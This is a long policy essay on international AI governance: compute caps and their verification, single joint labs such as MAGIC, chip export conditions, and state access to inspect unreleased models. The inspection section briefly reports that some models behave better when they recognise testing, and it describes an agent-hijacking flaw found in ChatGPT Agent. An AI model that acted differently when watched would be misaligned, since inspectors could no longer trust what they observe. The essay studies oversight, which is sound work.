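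Licensing might also protect the largest companies from competition. A hypothetical application cost of $10 million would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $50 million. The June draft tried to avoid this by covering only developers with revenue above $50 million. But a company below that cutoff can build an equally dangerous model, so a compute threshold is probably a safer way to exempt small firms. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on an H100 chip, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, and a developer that can afford that can probably afford an application. A public lab could run the required tests for free for newcomers just above the threshold, though they might not trust it with their models if it was also building a competing one.

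## Compute limits and a single joint project: MAGIC and its alternatives

A licensing office judges one model at a time, so a developer with a convincing application can get permission to train a very powerful one. A compute limit bans every training run above a certain size, however convincing the application. The strictest proposals combine such a limit with a joint public lab and let only that lab exceed it.

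### One permitted lab

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory for advanced AI and a ban on building it anywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper argues that audits of finished models are inadequate because a system might become dangerous during training.

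The ban would apply to training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent chips to most AI developers, to refuse larger runs, and would check that other members did the same. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this required no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already measure what their customers use, but it would for companies that own their chips. Google, for example, is both a frontier developer and a cloud provider, so it would be policing itself. The plan's longer-term measures would help more. They include a directory of AI chips, and export controls on chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines for countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

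The lab would have no connection to the internet. Its staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could not join similar projects after leaving. It would probably start with specialised systems for science and medicine and share the results with all members. It would develop general-purpose systems later, if at all.

### The difficulty moves to the moratorium

Because the law would hold back private developers, MAGIC would lead even if it spent years on models no better than the best of 2023, roughly the level at which Hausenloy and colleagues wanted it to start.

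This removes the trailing-lab problem by definition, but governments still have to agree to the moratorium, including those whose companies would have to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could impose national moratoria first, then build on them with a treaty and the lab. The order matters because a lab created after the moratorium can't serve as a substitute for it, while a lab created first is an ordinary trailing lab with unusually good security until the ban takes effect, which may never happen.

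*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) presented the plan to governments preparing for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, with separate draft statements on the lab, the compute limit and proof of safety. The first promised the lab an "exclusive mandate", but only the second would have stopped anyone else from doing the same work, so a government could have signed the first without restricting other developers. The timetable was more careful, since it began with one major country capping training on its own. Most of the major AI powers were then to sign a treaty within a year of the summit. By November 2024 no country had adopted such a cap and nobody had founded the lab, so the plan's failure did not produce a trailing public lab.

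### A treaty without a lab, and a higher ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the moratorium into a draft treaty that covers military as well as civilian AI. The draft bans systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers between 10^21 and 10^24 to show that they follow safeguards. It exempts no lab. Governments only promise to negotiate "in good faith" on an agency that would enforce the limits, study powerful AI, and lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

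The nuclear powers made a similar promise about disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that such promises guarantee little. But here the ban would already be in force during the talks about the agency. If the talks failed, the world would have a ban but no lab, which is the opposite of what critics of a trailing lab fear.

Miotti and colleagues later published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan. Countries would first stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to keep the ban stable, and finally work on AI that people can control. The plan brings back a joint lab, called GUARD, and sets a much higher compute ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the plan as banning training above 10^27 FLOP and requiring a licence above 10^25.

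On H100 chips at $2 an hour each, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million and a run of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. A limit of 10^24 would stop many medium-sized companies and universities, while a limit of 10^27 would affect only a few giant projects. The higher limit is easier to accept because it outlaws almost nothing that already exists, but it also allows much more dangerous models. *A Narrow Path* therefore has to rely more on its other rules, which include a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

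### Should the joint lab be exempt?

The case for a compute limit is that nobody yet knows how to build very powerful AI safely. One critic of MAGIC's exemption argued that this is equally true of an international lab. Crossing the limit could be catastrophic whoever does it, unless the limit is low enough to cross safely, in which case countries will want to cross it for their own projects. The critic also thought the public would accept an absolute ban more readily than one that exempts a single group.

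Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would build slowly, with its researchers first trying to make models of existing ability provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to slightly more capable models. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas, which they could do because MAGIC would have no competitors.

The lab's member countries would still have good reason to press for results, since they would have paid for it and given up private development in return for a share of the benefits. *Taking control* concedes that experts don't know how to show that such a system is safe, so a lab that followed its own rule strictly might never use the exemption. Even the lab's safety research could be risky. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest models much more capable.

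One way to avoid relying on the lab's restraint is to restrict what it may build. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes allowing very high-risk AI only in a joint lab and forbidding extreme-risk AI even there until sufficient safeguards exist. This would require telling the two categories apart before either kind of AI is built, which may not be possible.

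*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes capping training compute without creating a joint lab that may exceed the cap. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could reach in about a week at full theoretical speed. The world would lose the research that MAGIC might have done, but there would be no exempt lab to make a mistake. The ban would come rather late, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

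### Counting the computation

An inspector can estimate the computation in a training run from the model or from the hardware. For the model, a common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that the model uses on each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

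6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

To estimate compute from the hardware, the inspector multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main stage of training. Dividing the total number of operations by those chip-hours gives a plausible speed of roughly 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. If DeepSeek had declared only a tenth of those hours, the implied speed would have been higher than the chips can reach.

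This check works only if the inspector can trust at least some of the numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory reviewed eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and divided the task into three parts: watching known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

Known data centres are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could visit them, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training job to see whether they get the same result. If doubts remained, someone could switch the data centre off.

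Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require, and three companies produce the special memory. An agency could follow every AI chip from the factory to its final data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

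Hidden data centres are the weak point of compute limits. About 20 million frontier AI chips exist, and researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can generally spot a facility with 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling unit found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

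The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single satellite study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, particularly with help from whistleblowers. But a government actively hiding a facility might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Most countries import their AI chips, so exporters could sell only to those that accept inspection, as Haydn Belfield proposes. According to the Future of Life Institute, the joint lab in Belfield's plan would share its frontier models with the outside world under the inspection agency's supervision, so countries would get something in return for accepting inspection.

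*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is stricter. Only treaty members could own or operate chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and they would deny such chips to everyone else.

An import condition is easier to enforce than a bare promise. If a country turns inspectors away, the exporter can cancel the next shipment, and the country's existing chips will become outdated within a few years. The condition works much less well on chips that a country already has or can make itself. Brundage thinks China is quickly building its own supply chain.

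The condition also does little about American frontier developers. They are based in the country that designs most of the leading chips, and the US government would help decide who may import those chips. Unless the exporting countries also accept the safeguards, the result would be as uneven as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How better algorithms wear down a cap

A compute limit caps the computation a developer uses, which only roughly predicts how capable the model will be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation.

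Suppose a law caps training at 10^26 FLOP and the cap is never changed. After *t* years, a run at the cap would be as capable as a run of 10^26 × 6^*t* FLOP in the year the law passed. To keep capability constant, the cap would have to fall to 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* FLOP. The last two columns below assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Years since the law passed | What the unchanged cap allows | Cap that holds capability constant | Chip rent for a run at the lower cap | Time for that run on 1,000 H100s |
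| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $140 million | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | 16 months |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million | 80 days |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 | 13 days |

If a government leaves its compute cap unchanged for two years, the law looks just as strict but allows the equivalent of 36 times as much computation. Ministers could still cite it, so an unchanged cap could also provide legitimacy cover.

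Lowering the cap keeps it meaningful but makes it harder to enforce. In the first year, a violator would need 10,000 H100s running for more than nine months, in a building that satellite images would probably reveal. Two years later, a building a tenth of that size could exceed the lower cap in under three months, and many more groups could afford it. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, perhaps only 30, could gather enough chips for a leading model. Each cut would also outlaw training that companies had done legally the year before, so they would fight it.

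The sixfold figure is uncertain. If efficiency only tripled each year, a 36-fold erosion would take a little over three years instead of two. A strict cap might also slow these gains, because researchers discover many improvements through large experiments. Some improvements may work better in large runs than in small ones, which would help a secret project less than the table implies.

The calculation is not reliable over the 20-year delay that *A Narrow Path* proposes. If algorithms became six times more efficient every year, the paper's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, which a modern phone can perform in less than a second. Either algorithms will stop improving long before then, or a compute limit cannot hold for 20 years without restrictions on research as well.

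Frontier models already need less computation than many outsiders thought. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that many had used far less (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The figures include the later stages of training. A cap of 10^26 FLOP adopted on 1 January 2026 would therefore have left most of that year's Claude releases legal.

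In an online discussion on 5 December, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. A reply pointed out that "most" does not mean all. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26, and if the most dangerous abilities appear only in those models, a cap could still hold them back for a while. That is a fair defence of the cap, but it would delay those abilities by only a year or two.

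These plans include ways to address the problem. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC lower the threshold over time, and Miotti's treaty would require governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower the limit when algorithms improve, or raise it if that becomes safe.

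A yearly conference is probably too weak if every cut to the compute cap needs new agreement, since a single reluctant government could keep the old cap in place by doing nothing. A treaty could instead make the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless the agency found that progress had slowed. Companies would then have to argue for a pause in the cuts and would no longer benefit from delay.

A trailing public lab could help set that schedule. Every year, its researchers could retrain a model of known ability with the newest published methods and measure how much computation those methods saved. They could not include methods that companies kept secret, so they would probably underestimate the possible savings.

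### Limits on capability and on total computing

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do. A capability threshold might, for example, bar developers from further training a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Better algorithms would not weaken this kind of limit. But developers can't test an ability until the model has it, and a test may miss an ability that users later find. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using computation as a first filter for which models need closer examination. The AI Act's 10^25 presumption works roughly this way.

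*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would let a developer train a more general model if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control of the model was below some level, such as 0.002% a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. Even if each model met that standard, 50 of them would together carry a risk of about 0.1% a year. The larger difficulty is estimating the risk of each model. Engineers can estimate reactor risks from decades of operation and well-understood physics, but nobody has a comparable basis for saying that a new AI model's risk is 0.002% rather than 2%.

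The leading companies have recently discussed using pretraining loss, which is easier to calculate. It is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

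Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms become more efficient, because more efficient algorithms also lower the loss. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Each company would also make its own commitment, which would not be legally binding.

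Limits on total computing would also restrict two activities that a cap on single training runs does not. The first is experiments to find better algorithms, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The second is running finished models. With more computing, a company can run many more copies of a model or have it spend longer on a hard problem.

A speed limit on whole data centres would deal with both. *A Narrow Path* bans facilities above 10^19 operations a second, which is about 10,000 H100s at full theoretical speed. At normal efficiency, such a facility would need almost eight years to reach the plan's training cap of 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit is far stricter than the cap. It would force companies to break up existing data centres, and an agency would have to stop them from linking many small ones into a large one.

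Aguirre would enforce limits partly through the chips. Each chip would need its digital licence renewed regularly, and a regulator could shut down a model by refusing renewal. The chips could also produce proof of what code and data a developer had used in training. This would work better on new chips with the feature built in than on the millions already in use.

Limits on computation have a clear advantage over rules on release because they also apply to models that a company does not release. Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Anthropic model then on sale.

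### Bringing the leading companies inside

Governments could start with the companies that already lead instead of building a new lab and shutting everyone else down. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a joint project that would begin with secure chips and data centres. The participants would then pool their safety research and agree on how to proceed. They would build more capable models together only after that, and finally share weaker versions with the world.

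Companies would join gradually. One might commit 1% of its computing, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. They could also sign conditional promises that took effect only when enough others had signed. This would be much easier to start than MAGIC, since no company would have to give up everything at once. But at 1% each, the project would have far less computing than any of its large members, so it would begin as a trailing lab while they continued their own AI development as before. The risk of it giving cover to that private development would be greatest in those early years, when it had famous members but very little power over them.

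One of Brundage's reasons for companies to join makes this worse. By cooperating, a company could "protect itself from being regulated out of existence or nationalized". That may help recruit companies, but it also gives them a motive to use membership to displace regulation. Governments could guard against this by passing binding rules for members before the project opened, rather than offering membership as an alternative to regulation.

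Companies that stayed outside the joint project would have few duties at first. Brundage would leave small and slow projects alone. International law might not yet prohibit a rival frontier project, so members would track it through surveillance and espionage. They would rely on having more chips, better researchers and more secrets than anyone else.

Brundage admits that outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down for safety. He also can't rule out that some abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, become dangerous at a fixed level of capability. A large lead would then be less useful, because better algorithms would eventually let outsiders reach that level.

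Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes stricter treatment of outsiders. The research organisation models its plan on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States and other countries started in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

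The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have a switch that could shut them down.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the work, so it would not need a research staff as large as a frontier developer's. It would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought acknowledges that this would speed up AI development, but would accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it. That trade is worthwhile only if the project uses its lead to slow down later.

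Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The detailed version of the plan limits the ban to frontier models for AI research and development. This could leave a large loophole, since a company might describe the same model as accounting software. A company that did not win a contract could buy shares in the project but would get no vote.

Countries that stayed out of the project but stopped frontier training would receive cheap, restricted access to its models, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. These terms give outsiders a much clearer reason to stop than Brundage's plan, but they would probably not persuade China if it thought it could win.

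| Plan | Companies left outside | Countries left outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Must not train above the limit; may build smaller systems | Lose access to AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| Brundage's joint project | No duty to stop at first, though a ban could follow | Members watch them through intelligence services |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Must stop frontier training in member countries; may buy shares | Share the benefits if they stop; lose AI-related trade if they don't |
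| Regulated companies with open shareholding | May keep developing under their government's rules | May buy shares and may also run rival projects |

Brundage thinks his plan might fail as the Baruch Plan did, but points out that the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one was.

### Regulated companies with shareholders everywhere

Forethought acknowledges that, compared with well-regulated private development, the single project it proposes would concentrate power, could reduce innovation and might make worse decisions. Someone who takes these drawbacks seriously may prefer to leave AI with private companies and change who owns them.

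Under a 2025 proposal called open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. Their boards would meet more often and have more means of internal oversight. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or single them out for punitive taxes. Placing data centres in several countries would make it harder for the government to break that promise.

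The main argument for the model is that it could start soon. It uses company law and property rights that courts already enforce, and it is fairly close to how AI development works now. Investors in a rival country would also have some reason to want the leading company to succeed. That might make their government less eager to race, although a government that feared for its security would probably build its own AI as well.

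Supporters also claim that the model is fairer than a purely American government project. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Supporters estimate 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. That is only slightly better, and a joint project that gave every person an equal share would be near 0. Supporters reply that governments with power and money are unlikely to agree to such a project.

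Open global investment does not involve a trailing public lab that could give cover to private development. But it mainly determines who owns the companies and leaves the safety rules to governments. With strict rules, it could be safer than a joint project that started small and did not restrict its members, but with weak rules it would only add shareholders to today's system.

Public shareholdings could also provide cover. If a national fund bought 2% of a frontier developer, the finance minister could tell voters that the country had a say in AI, even though the fund's votes could not stop a training run and its shares would not entitle it to inspect an unreleased model. The minister would also have a reason to oppose rules that slowed the company down, because the fund would profit from its growth.

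## Obligations to give a public lab access to private models

A government can examine an unreleased model only if the developer consents or the law requires access. A trailing lab would need such a law more than most public bodies, because it can't build a comparable model to study. Chatham House expects a public institute to depend on what AI companies choose to tell it unless they have a duty to share information, as aerospace companies do.

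### Three meanings of access

People use the word "access" for three different arrangements. Inspection means examining a model to see whether it is dangerous. Use means applying the model to practical tasks, for example in a laboratory or a hospital. Acquisition means obtaining the technology itself, such as a model's weights or the chips needed to train one.

Only inspection bears directly on the risk from private development. A biologist who uses a model to predict the shapes of proteins learns how accurate its predictions are without learning whether it could help someone make a weapon. Acquiring a model's weights can add to the risk, because a second organisation then has to protect them from theft.

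Inspection reduces risk only if someone acts on the findings. But when a minister says "the companies have given us access," people could take that to mean the models are being checked for safety, even if the companies have only donated computing time.

### What an inspector gets to see

Inspections differ in depth, and developers have more reason to resist the deeper ones.

| What the developer provides | What an inspector can learn | What may stay hidden |
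| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary queries, like a customer's | How the model behaves towards its users | Rare behaviour, and abilities the model refuses to show |
| A version with reduced or no safeguards | What the model could do for a thief, or for a user who defeated the safeguards | How the developer's own staff use it |
| Internal records | Failed tests, accidents and the developer's response to them | Anything nobody recorded |
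| The weights, on the developer's premises | Some of the model's inner workings, and whether extra training brings out hidden abilities | Whatever researchers can't yet read from weights |

A developer could also grant access but allow too few test sessions to reveal much. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of every 1,000. An inspector who runs *n* independent sessions has a 0.999^*n* chance of never seeing it, which is 37% after 1,000 sessions and 5% after 3,000. If the behaviour is ten times rarer, reaching 5% takes about 30,000 sessions.

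Internal records can partly make up for a small quota. If a developer's staff had run the same model a million times and kept the logs, a search of them should turn up about 100 cases of the rarer behaviour. Some models also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which is another reason to examine records of ordinary use.

Inspectors can examine a model during training, before the developer starts using it internally, or before release. During training the model is only partly finished, but the developer can still stop cheaply. Before internal use, the model is complete, and the developer hasn't yet used it to work on the company's code or help design its successor. By release, the developer may have been using it for both for months, and usually has a launch date it doesn't want to miss. A right to inspect models only before release would not yet have covered the three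 unreleased models that Anthropic described in December 2026.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both test frontier models before release, and neither can compel a developer to hand one over.

The British institute is itself a trailing public AI lab, since it studies advanced AI with government money but has no frontier models of its own. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in an October 2023 speech, in which he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and offered testing inside government instead. The institute comes closer than any other AI body to what critics of a trailing lab describe, because Sunak openly presented it as the alternative to early rules.

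It is harder to say that the institute displaced a rule. Sunak's government had no frontier AI bill to drop. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but had not put a bill before Parliament by the end of 2025. Ministers also wanted American investment and good relations with Washington, which would explain the delay even if the institute played no part.

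The British institute gets its access through voluntary cooperation. The government has signed memoranda with companies including OpenAI, but these are not legally binding. If the institute finds a problem, it tells the developer, which decides what to do.

The American centre, CAISI, has more formal arrangements. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. An agreement can commit a company to particular terms, but the company chooses whether to sign. NIST mentions "voluntary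 product improvements" as a result of the work but does not mention any power to delay a release.

The two institutes' work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that voluntary inspection can find security flaws and get them fixed. This OpenAI product could operate a web browser and carry out tasks for its user. By OpenAI's account, the American centre found two new security flaws in the released product that together could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

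The British institute tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, along with those of GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and details of internal policy. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, enforcement, or training.

This work was useful, and outsiders with only a customer's access would probably have found less. But the company and the inspectors both wanted the flaw fixed, since no company wants to sell a product that strangers can hijack, and the repair took a day. A finding that called for holding back a flagship model for six months would strain a voluntary arrangement much more.

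### Inspection that the public can't see

Much of the voluntary 30-day review under President Trump's June 2026 order is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the review covers models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold and takes place before the developer releases them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

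The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments, since the centres don't depend on the developers for money.

The executive order gives nobody the power to block a model's release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements. Representative Don Beyer, who later sponsored the SAFE AI draft, complained that companies could still release powerful models under the order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

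Outsiders have little chance to judge how well the testing works. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the White House and several leading companies published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It too is voluntary, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a step towards self-regulation.

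The American centre has meanwhile moved closer to the president. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House. By November, CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

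These changes could make inspection more effective, because a White House official can put more pressure on a company than a small testing office can. They also make it easier to hide an unwelcome result. A president who opposes strict rules has little reason to publicise results that seem to justify them, and Congress can't cite evidence it has never seen. An institute in that position could provide quite good cover, because ministers or officials could truthfully say that experts had tested the models, and nobody could question the results.

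### Donated access and the donors

Companies have been much more willing to offer models and computing power for science. The European Commission launched RAISE, its programme for AI in science, in November 2025 with €107 million, according to Semafor's *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China*. In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to add to that. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Mistral, Nvidia, the drug company Sanofi, the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation as the first to pledge.

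A pledge can consist of models, computing time, data, software, training or money. The giver must show sustained support for science beyond its direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review progress every year. Mistral and CERN will build what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics.

Google's offer has the clearest terms. Up to 200 scientists will get its research tools and $3 million in computing credits, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is $15,000 each, enough to rent one H100 chip for about ten months at $2 an hour. At that price, all the credits would buy 1.5% of the chip-hours that EFAI reportedly expects every year. The tools include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the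 weather. They may well speed up research, but Europe will learn almost nothing from them about whether Google's most capable general models are safe.

Donations could make public researchers reluctant to criticise the companies that support them. A researcher who needs the same credits for the next project may avoid subjects that would annoy the donor, even if nobody asks them to. The danger seems small for RAISE. The Commission picks the scientists who receive Google's tools, according to trend.at's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026), and climate scientists and cancer researchers rarely have to assess Google.

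Computing time from a company creates a larger conflict of interest when the recipients study AI safety. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million over five years. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that this is computing time rather than cash, that Nvidia's cloud partners will supply it, and that nobody had yet signed a contract. The work will use Nvidia's software for running AI agents. Nvidia isn't a frontier developer like OpenAI, but a compute limit would hurt its sales. A British researcher who came to favour such a limit would be arguing against the business interests of the company that provided their computing time.

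American public research has a similar problem on a larger scale. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are giving $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme, according to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026). These gifts would make it harder for the department to take on the testing role that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed.

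No recipient of these gifts is known to have softened a finding. A lab could still protect itself by paying for whatever its inspectors use and accepting donations only for other work. It could also insist on gifts that the donor can't cancel halfway through. Neither measure would help much if the lab had no other way to access the donor's models, because even a well-funded inspector would then need to stay on good terms with the company.

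### Paying for access with land and electricity

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) makes using AI the main aim of European policy. It argues that Europe will need guaranteed access to the most capable models, and concentrates on getting that access from foreign companies because a successful European project would cost so much. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, names the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition chief Margrethe Vestager among the people behind the strategy. No company or government paid for the work. Industry experts could comment on drafts but could not veto anything.

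According to Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, the strategy puts the cost of a serious attempt to catch up at about €800 billion over the first three years and describes a half-hearted attempt as probably the worst choice. The €800 billion is roughly 25 times what CFG asked for and 800 times EFAI's initial funding. EFAI can reply that it wants to find new architectures rather than copy existing models for less money. The warning about half-hearted attempts would apply to EFAI if its founders later decided to compete with general-purpose models on a similar budget.

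The strategy proposes a trade called "compute for access". AI companies are short of places to build data centres, and parts of Europe have cheap electricity or old industrial sites with large grid connections. A host country would offer a company a site and a quick permit. In return, the company would sign a contract giving Europeans the same access to its models as customers in its home country, including early-access programmes for selected partners. A company that broke the contract could lose its favourable electricity supply, and in an extreme case the host could redirect the chips to someone else.

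Events in 2026 show why Europeans might want such obligations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). On 12 June, according to Nič, the US government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched them off for every customer.

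A contract would help if a company preferred other customers. It would help less if the American government restricted access, because a company that had to break either a European contract or American law would probably break the contract. Europe could then cut off the data centre's electricity, but that would not give it the model. The strategy would also use Europe's strong positions in the AI supply chain, especially ASML's chipmaking machines, which might deter Washington from restricting access for long.

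A contract that made it costly for a company to withdraw its model would weaken one threat the company could use to oppose strict rules. But it wouldn't give anyone the right to check the model for danger. A host country could also require that, by granting a permit for a site only if inspectors can test any frontier model that runs there.

### What an access duty would have to specify

A law that only required developers to "cooperate" with a public lab would let them decide every difficult question themselves. The law would need to settle at least the following matters.

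A duty to give a public lab access should cover models that a company keeps for internal use. It should also name the levels of inspection, since "access" could otherwise mean a customer account. The lab's inspectors also need a list of all large training runs and the right to check it against the company's computing records. Otherwise they would see only what the company declared, as the nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. The duty should also set a minimum amount of testing, so that a company could not comply by allowing only a few tests.

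The law should also set deadlines. Suppose a developer had 14 days to provide a finished model, the lab had 30 days to test it, and the regulator had 14 days to respond. The process would take 58 days, during which the developer could not use the model outside a test environment. Evaluators already stationed in the company, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, could shorten this by studying earlier versions during training. Small updates would need a faster process.

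Secrecy rules have to protect both the company and the tests. Inspectors should face penalties for leaking a company's methods. The company shouldn't see all the test questions, because it could train the model to pass them. A lab that also builds models would have to separate its inspectors from its model builders and stop them from changing jobs for a year or two. EFAI would need this separation more than most labs, because private partners are paying for much of its work, and some may compete with the companies it would inspect.

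The lab also needs to be free to publish without the company's approval. It can't be as open as the genome laboratories were under the Bermuda Principles, because a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But it could publish within 60 days which model it tested, what kind of danger it found and whether the company had dealt with it, and hold back the details. The regulator should settle disputes about what to withhold, because the company would have a reason to call every embarrassing result dangerous.

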